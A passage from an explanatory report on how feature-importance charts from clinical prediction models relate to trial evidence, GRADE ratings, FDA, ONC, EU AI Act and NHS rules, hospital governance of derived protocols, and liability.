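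If the emulated trial still supports the claim after these checks, the claim is worth testing in a randomised trial. If it doesn't, some analysts will have spent a few months on the claim, but no patient's treatment will have changed because of it.

### The randomised trial

The VASSPR trial is already testing this claim. Each hospital follows a strategy set by the month rather than by the doctor's impression of the patient.

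Before a trial like this begins, its designers should set rules for stopping it early. An independent committee might review the deaths halfway through. It would usually stop the trial for benefit only if the evidence were overwhelming, often a p-value below 0.001, because early differences tend to shrink as more patients enrol. It would need less evidence to stop for harm, for example clearly more deaths or more patients losing fingers or toes in the early group.

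The trial may not settle the question. With about 2,050 patients and a death rate near 33%, the uncertainty in the difference between groups is roughly 4 percentage points either way. If the true risk ratio is 0.95, as in earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, deaths would fall from 33% to about 31.4%, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A finding of no significant difference, with nearly equal death rates in the two groups, would therefore rule out the large benefit that OVISS suggested but not a small one.

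Subgroup results will be even less certain. If patients with high lactate seem to benefit and the others don't, researchers should run another trial in patients with high lactate, even if lactate was near the top of the feature-importance chart. They also should not assume that the sickest patients benefit most. *From Average to Individual* describes an analysis of the steroid dexamethasone for preventing nausea, in which patients' estimated benefit was unrelated to their predicted risk.

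Nobody knows whether early vasopressin works, and it can cause patients to lose fingers. Those are reasons to wait for trials, though some clinicians will object that patients could die in the meantime if the drug does work. Alternating between the old and new practices by month is also not much harder than changing everyone's practice at once, and it lets the hospital find out whether the change helped. The case for acting without a trial is stronger when the action carries little risk. For example, no one needs a 2,000-patient trial before using a chart that prompts doctors to check on patients sooner.

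### Grading the evidence

Guideline panels usually use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from patient records usually starts at low, mainly because of confounding. Panels lower the rating if the studies have a risk of bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or cover different patients or treatments from those in the recommendation, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

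A panel would probably rate the certainty of evidence from an emulated trial of early vasopressin as low. The rating for VASSPR would start at high, and the panel would lower it to moderate if the confidence interval included both a worthwhile benefit and a harm. The panel might lower the rating again for hospitals very unlike the trial's thirteen in Utah and Idaho.

The SHAP chart would get no GRADE rating, because GRADE rates estimates of an effect and the chart doesn't estimate how many deaths early vasopressin prevents. A panel can use GRADE on a prediction model, as the bowel-preparation review did, but the rating then applies to the model's performance. A high rating would mean that the model predicts well, but a reader could easily mistake it for support for a treatment.

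The panel then decides whether to make a strong or a conditional recommendation, weighing the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefit, the harms, the cost and what patients want. Low-certainty evidence can support a conditional recommendation if the harms are small, so a good emulated trial may sometimes be enough. For early vasopressin, a sensible panel would probably wait for VASSPR. If the trial showed a clear benefit, the panel would recommend starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min, the rule it tested. The recommendation would be the same whether time since onset, lactate or another feature had ranked first in the model.

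## What do regulators and hospitals require?

Most of the law on prediction models applies to software that a company or hospital supplies for use on patients. It covers what the supplier must test and disclose, and it hardly mentions feature rankings. If someone copies a ranking from a journal into a ward protocol, this law may not apply, and the hospital would have to control how the ranking is used.

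### The FDA's condition of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version published three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that exempt software must meet four conditions:

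- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives a clinician recommendations to consider, and does not issue directives.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

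A feature chart could help with only the last condition. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and intended users, listing the inputs it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show the relevant information for each patient and anything that is unknown.

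A feature ranking isn't on that list and can't replace the items that are. The *E. coli* chart shows the five inputs that moved the predictions most, which covers part of one item. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction would learn more from the model's AUROC, how the training data were balanced, and a warning that the patient's potassium result is a day old. A local explanation comes closer, but it can't show what information the model lacks.

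"Independently review" also means something different for a model than for a rule. If software reports that a patient fits the approved use of a cancer drug, a doctor can read the drug's label and check the diagnosis and biopsy result. But nobody can recalculate a prediction from 28 features at the bedside. The best available review is to check how well the model predicted outcomes for similar patients, which a feature-importance ranking doesn't show.

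One weakness of the condition is that it covers what the software is meant to enable but not how clinicians use it. The FDA takes automation bias seriously, and Faruq and Deoras describe two kinds of error it causes, following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. But their list includes no request for developers to test whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. In Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model.

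### Which models are devices?

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, since a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same, but for events in the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
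| The same as the first, but also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Regulates as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates as a device |
| Detects sepsis or stroke and sends an alert | Regulates as a device |

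In the two cases the FDA treats leniently, the software gives a single specific output, so it fails the condition about recommendations. The FDA allows this when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

By analogy, the FDA would probably be lenient with a model of complications after joint replacement if surgeons used it weeks before the operation. The OVISS rule, used every hour to decide whether to start vasopressin, would almost certainly count as a device. The *E. coli* model is harder to classify. It would probably count as a device if it sent alerts about intensive-care patients, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

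The genetic example also applies to new predictors that developers find with SHAP. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care. The meningitis model ranked narrowing of the coronary arteries first, but a high ranking in the developer's own chart is not such a source. Software that relied on a feature like this could lose its exemption.

### US disclosure rules that are about to end

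Electronic health record software has separate rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, validation and known risks, but have never included a feature ranking. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

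ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, abolishes both duties. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the duties still apply in early December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor models for drift.

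ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Clinicians probably did ignore the cards, but most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software. A hospital that tests a model needs the developer's published claim to compare its own result with. For example, the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model was alarming partly because Epic had reported a much higher AUROC.

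Nonalgorithmic argues that many tools fall outside FDA review, so the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for them. This is slightly too pessimistic, because software stays outside FDA review partly by letting clinicians review the basis for its advice, and developers who follow the FDA's recommendations will still describe their data and validation. However, the recommendations aren't binding, and nobody checks the description of exempt software before a hospital buys it.

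The nondiscrimination rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to health-care providers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule includes non-automated tools, so it can cover a printed flow chart. A ward protocol based on the *E. coli* ranking, whose top two features are sex and age, would need this check even without software.

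### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most prediction models that guide diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk regardless of device law, including triage of emergency patients.

None of the European Union's duties for high-risk AI applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, these are delays of 16 and 12 months, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 without rolling back any rules already in force.

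Three articles bear on explanations.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the risks of foreseeable misuse. They need to include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't oblige suppliers to provide a SHAP chart. If a supplier does include one, the instructions should arguably warn against using it to choose drug doses, since the interviews with German cardiologists suggest that some doctors would consider it when doing so, which makes the misreading foreseeable. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would be one way to give this warning.

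Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. This goes further than the FDA's condition because it concerns the overseers' abilities as well as the information they receive. It would be hard to show that a clinician who mistakes a long bar on a feature-importance chart for a treatment effect can interpret the output correctly.

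Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the stand-alone uses listed in the Act. It could apply to a patient given low priority by a triage system, but not to an intensive-care patient whose doctors relied on a model regulated as a medical device. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the duties for listed systems begin. An average feature-importance chart would be a poor answer to a request for an explanation because it is the same for every patient.

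Device law already requires a manufacturer to evaluate a model clinically, manage its risks and monitor its performance after sale, and the AI Act repeats some of these requirements. *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, a commentary on the May 2026 political agreement, describes a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where device law covers similar ground. The European Commission is to apply the mechanism through further legislation, but had given no details at the time. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 should assume it will have to meet both sets of rules. The agreement also narrowed the definition of a product's "safety component", but that is unlikely to help the maker of a prediction model that is itself the device.

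EU device law exempts software that a hospital makes and uses itself from most requirements, if the hospital has a quality system, documents the software and can justify not buying an equivalent product. Under the AI Act, however, an organisation that changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A hospital could take on these duties if it started using a bed-planning model to decide who gets intensive care.

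### UK device law and NHS safety standards

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations cover software that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

The NHS in England has two further standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how staff will control it, and a clinical safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. A Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work.

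Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that these standards suit software that always behaves the same way and don't define what evidence AI needs. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points:

| Stage | Explanation evidence |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Average importance charts, to find what the model depends on |
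| Checking the design | Local explanations, to see if the reasoning matches clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Deciding to release | A summary linking the findings to the safety case |
| Monitoring in use | Changes in the explanations over time |

A chart of average feature importance belongs in the hazard log. If the *E. coli* model's chart were there, a safety officer could note that sedative use ranks in the top five and that predictions may shift if the unit changes its sedation policy, then assign someone to check. Requiring evidence that clinicians understand the explanations would also fill a gap in the FDA's approach. The second stage is weaker, because insulin in the kidney simulation also matched clinical expectations.

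The proposal does not change the standards. It is a conceptual paper that uses a simulated sepsis warning system as its worked example, so nobody yet knows whether the extra evidence would reveal hazards that safety officers miss.

### What happens when a chart leaves the software

The rules that apply to a feature-importance pattern depend mostly on the form it takes. For example, an intensive-care consultant might read the *E. coli* paper and add a line to the unit's sedation protocol: "Sedation is a major risk factor for *E. coli* infection; reduce where possible." The hospital would then be using the pattern without ever running the model.

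| Form of the pattern | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in a journal article | No device rules | Neither device law nor the AI Act | No device rules |
| Line in a printed protocol | Nondiscrimination rule | Neither device law nor the AI Act | Neither device law nor the NHS software standards |
| Cut-off programmed as an alert | A device unless it meets the four conditions | Often a device, but probably not AI if people set the rule | NHS software standards, and possibly device law |
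| Model running on patient records | A device unless it meets the four conditions | Usually a device and high-risk AI | NHS software standards, and usually device law |

The printed protocol is subject to the fewest rules, although it could affect every patient in the unit. A regulated model would have to come with information about its accuracy and limits, but the protocol contains only a sentence, and after a year or two the staff may not remember where that sentence came from.

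A device regulator could not easily change this. Hospitals routinely write protocols from textbooks, trials and experience, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A rule that treated every protocol containing a statistic as a device would be unworkable.

Responsibility therefore falls on the people who turn the chart into an instruction. The paper described a model and may even have included a warning not to infer causes. The consultant who wrote the line, the committee that approved it and the hospital that issued it decided that the chart justified a change in care. Clinicians remain responsible for how they apply the protocol to a patient, but a nurse on a night shift can't be expected to look up its source.

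### What the hospital should do

Many hospitals are starting to keep a list of the AI tools they use. Such a list would miss the sedation protocol, because the unit doesn't use an AI tool. The list should therefore include protocols, order sets and teaching slides that rely on a model's output, and link each one to that model. Without these links, a hospital could switch off a model because its rankings change with every refit, but leave a protocol based on one of those rankings posted for years.

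An entry for a protocol based on the hematocrit curve for hip and knee replacement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Refer patients with a hematocrit below 38% for an anaemia check before surgery |
| Source of the cut-off | Partial dependence plot from a US model of 30-day complications |
| What the plot shows | Where one model's average predicted risk rises faster |
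| What it does not show | Whether treating anaemia prevents complications, which treatment to use, or whether one cut-off suits both sexes |
| Evidence for the action | Trials and guidelines on treating anaemia before surgery, cited separately |
| Clinical owner | A named consultant anaesthetist |
| Records | Referrals, overrides with reasons, postponed operations, transfusions |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if the guidelines change |
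| Withdraw if | The cited evidence no longer supports it, or operations are postponed with no fall in transfusions |

The evidence row is the most useful. If nobody can fill it in, the protocol depends entirely on a chart, and the hospital should withdraw the protocol or treat it as a research question. If the owner can fill it in, the protocol could often cite the trials and leave out the chart.

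One person with the authority to withdraw the protocol should own it. Staff at Singapore General Hospital weren't sure whose job it was to act on a surgical risk score, and a protocol with no software behind it can even more easily be left without an owner.

The same warning should appear wherever staff see the chart. "SHAP values are not causal" is accurate but requires too much background knowledge. A better label for the *E. coli* chart would be "This chart does not show that reducing sedation prevents infection." Training can be short and should use the charts that staff will see in their own unit. Their answers to the three comprehension questions about stopping sedation, third and sixth place, and missing features would show whether the training had worked.

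Hospitals should also record when clinicians depart from a model's advice or a protocol based on it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what such records can show, from a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to pay for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. The pilot isn't bedside care, and Medicare pays the software companies partly from the savings on refusals, but calculating the reversal rate still required a record of both decisions.

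An override record should include the clinician's reason and what happened to the patient. Without these, a high override rate could mean either that the advice is bad or that clinicians are ignoring good advice. A very low rate may mean that staff trust the chart too much.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 source attributes into the purchase contract for software they buy, and ask for them again with every update. That seems sensible, especially for small hospitals, if several can share the same contract wording. After 28 December, no federal certification rule will require developers to keep managing these tools' risks, so hospitals should also agree who will measure performance and who can switch the model off.

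Incident reporting has a similar gap. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but a printed protocol isn't a device. Hospitals could add a question to their own incident forms about whether a model, a risk score or a protocol based on one played a part. Without that question, people investigating why a patient pulled out a breathing tube under light sedation might never consider the *E. coli* chart.

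### Who is liable for following or ignoring a chart?

Courts usually judge clinicians by what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same situation. In 2019, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI advice under US law and concluded that a physician who follows the standard of care is generally protected from liability, even after rejecting advice that turns out to be right. A physician who departs from that standard because of wrong advice and injures the patient can be liable. This gives clinicians a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, and could lead them to ignore a good model.

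A feature chart is weak support for either side in court. If a doctor reduced a patient's sedation because of the chart and the patient was harmed, the chart would not show that the change was reasonable, because it doesn't estimate the effect of reducing sedation. If a doctor kept the sedation unchanged and the patient developed an infection, the family would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have reduced it and that doing so would have prevented the infection, and the chart shows neither.

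English law is similar. A doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision, but since *Bolitho* in 1997 courts can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. A doctor who justified a decision by saying that the model ranked a feature fourth would be open to that objection, even if several experts had reasoned the same way.

If a hospital has validated a model and requires staff to examine anyone it flags within an hour, ignoring an alert without a reason could be evidence of negligence. Courts may consider a hospital's written protocols when deciding what its staff should have done, so a hospital that turns a feature-importance chart into a protocol can create a standard for judging its own clinicians. A doctor who rightly departed from the protocol by keeping a patient sedated might then have to explain why. The hospital could also be liable for issuing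 an unsafe instruction and for its employees' mistakes in following one.

Product liability law is unlikely to help a patient injured by care based on a printed chart. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient could claim against the maker of a defective prediction model without proving negligence. But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper's health column, which recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A patient harmed by a protocol based on a journal's feature chart would probably have to claim against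 the hospital, which would need to show why it had thought the protocol was safe.
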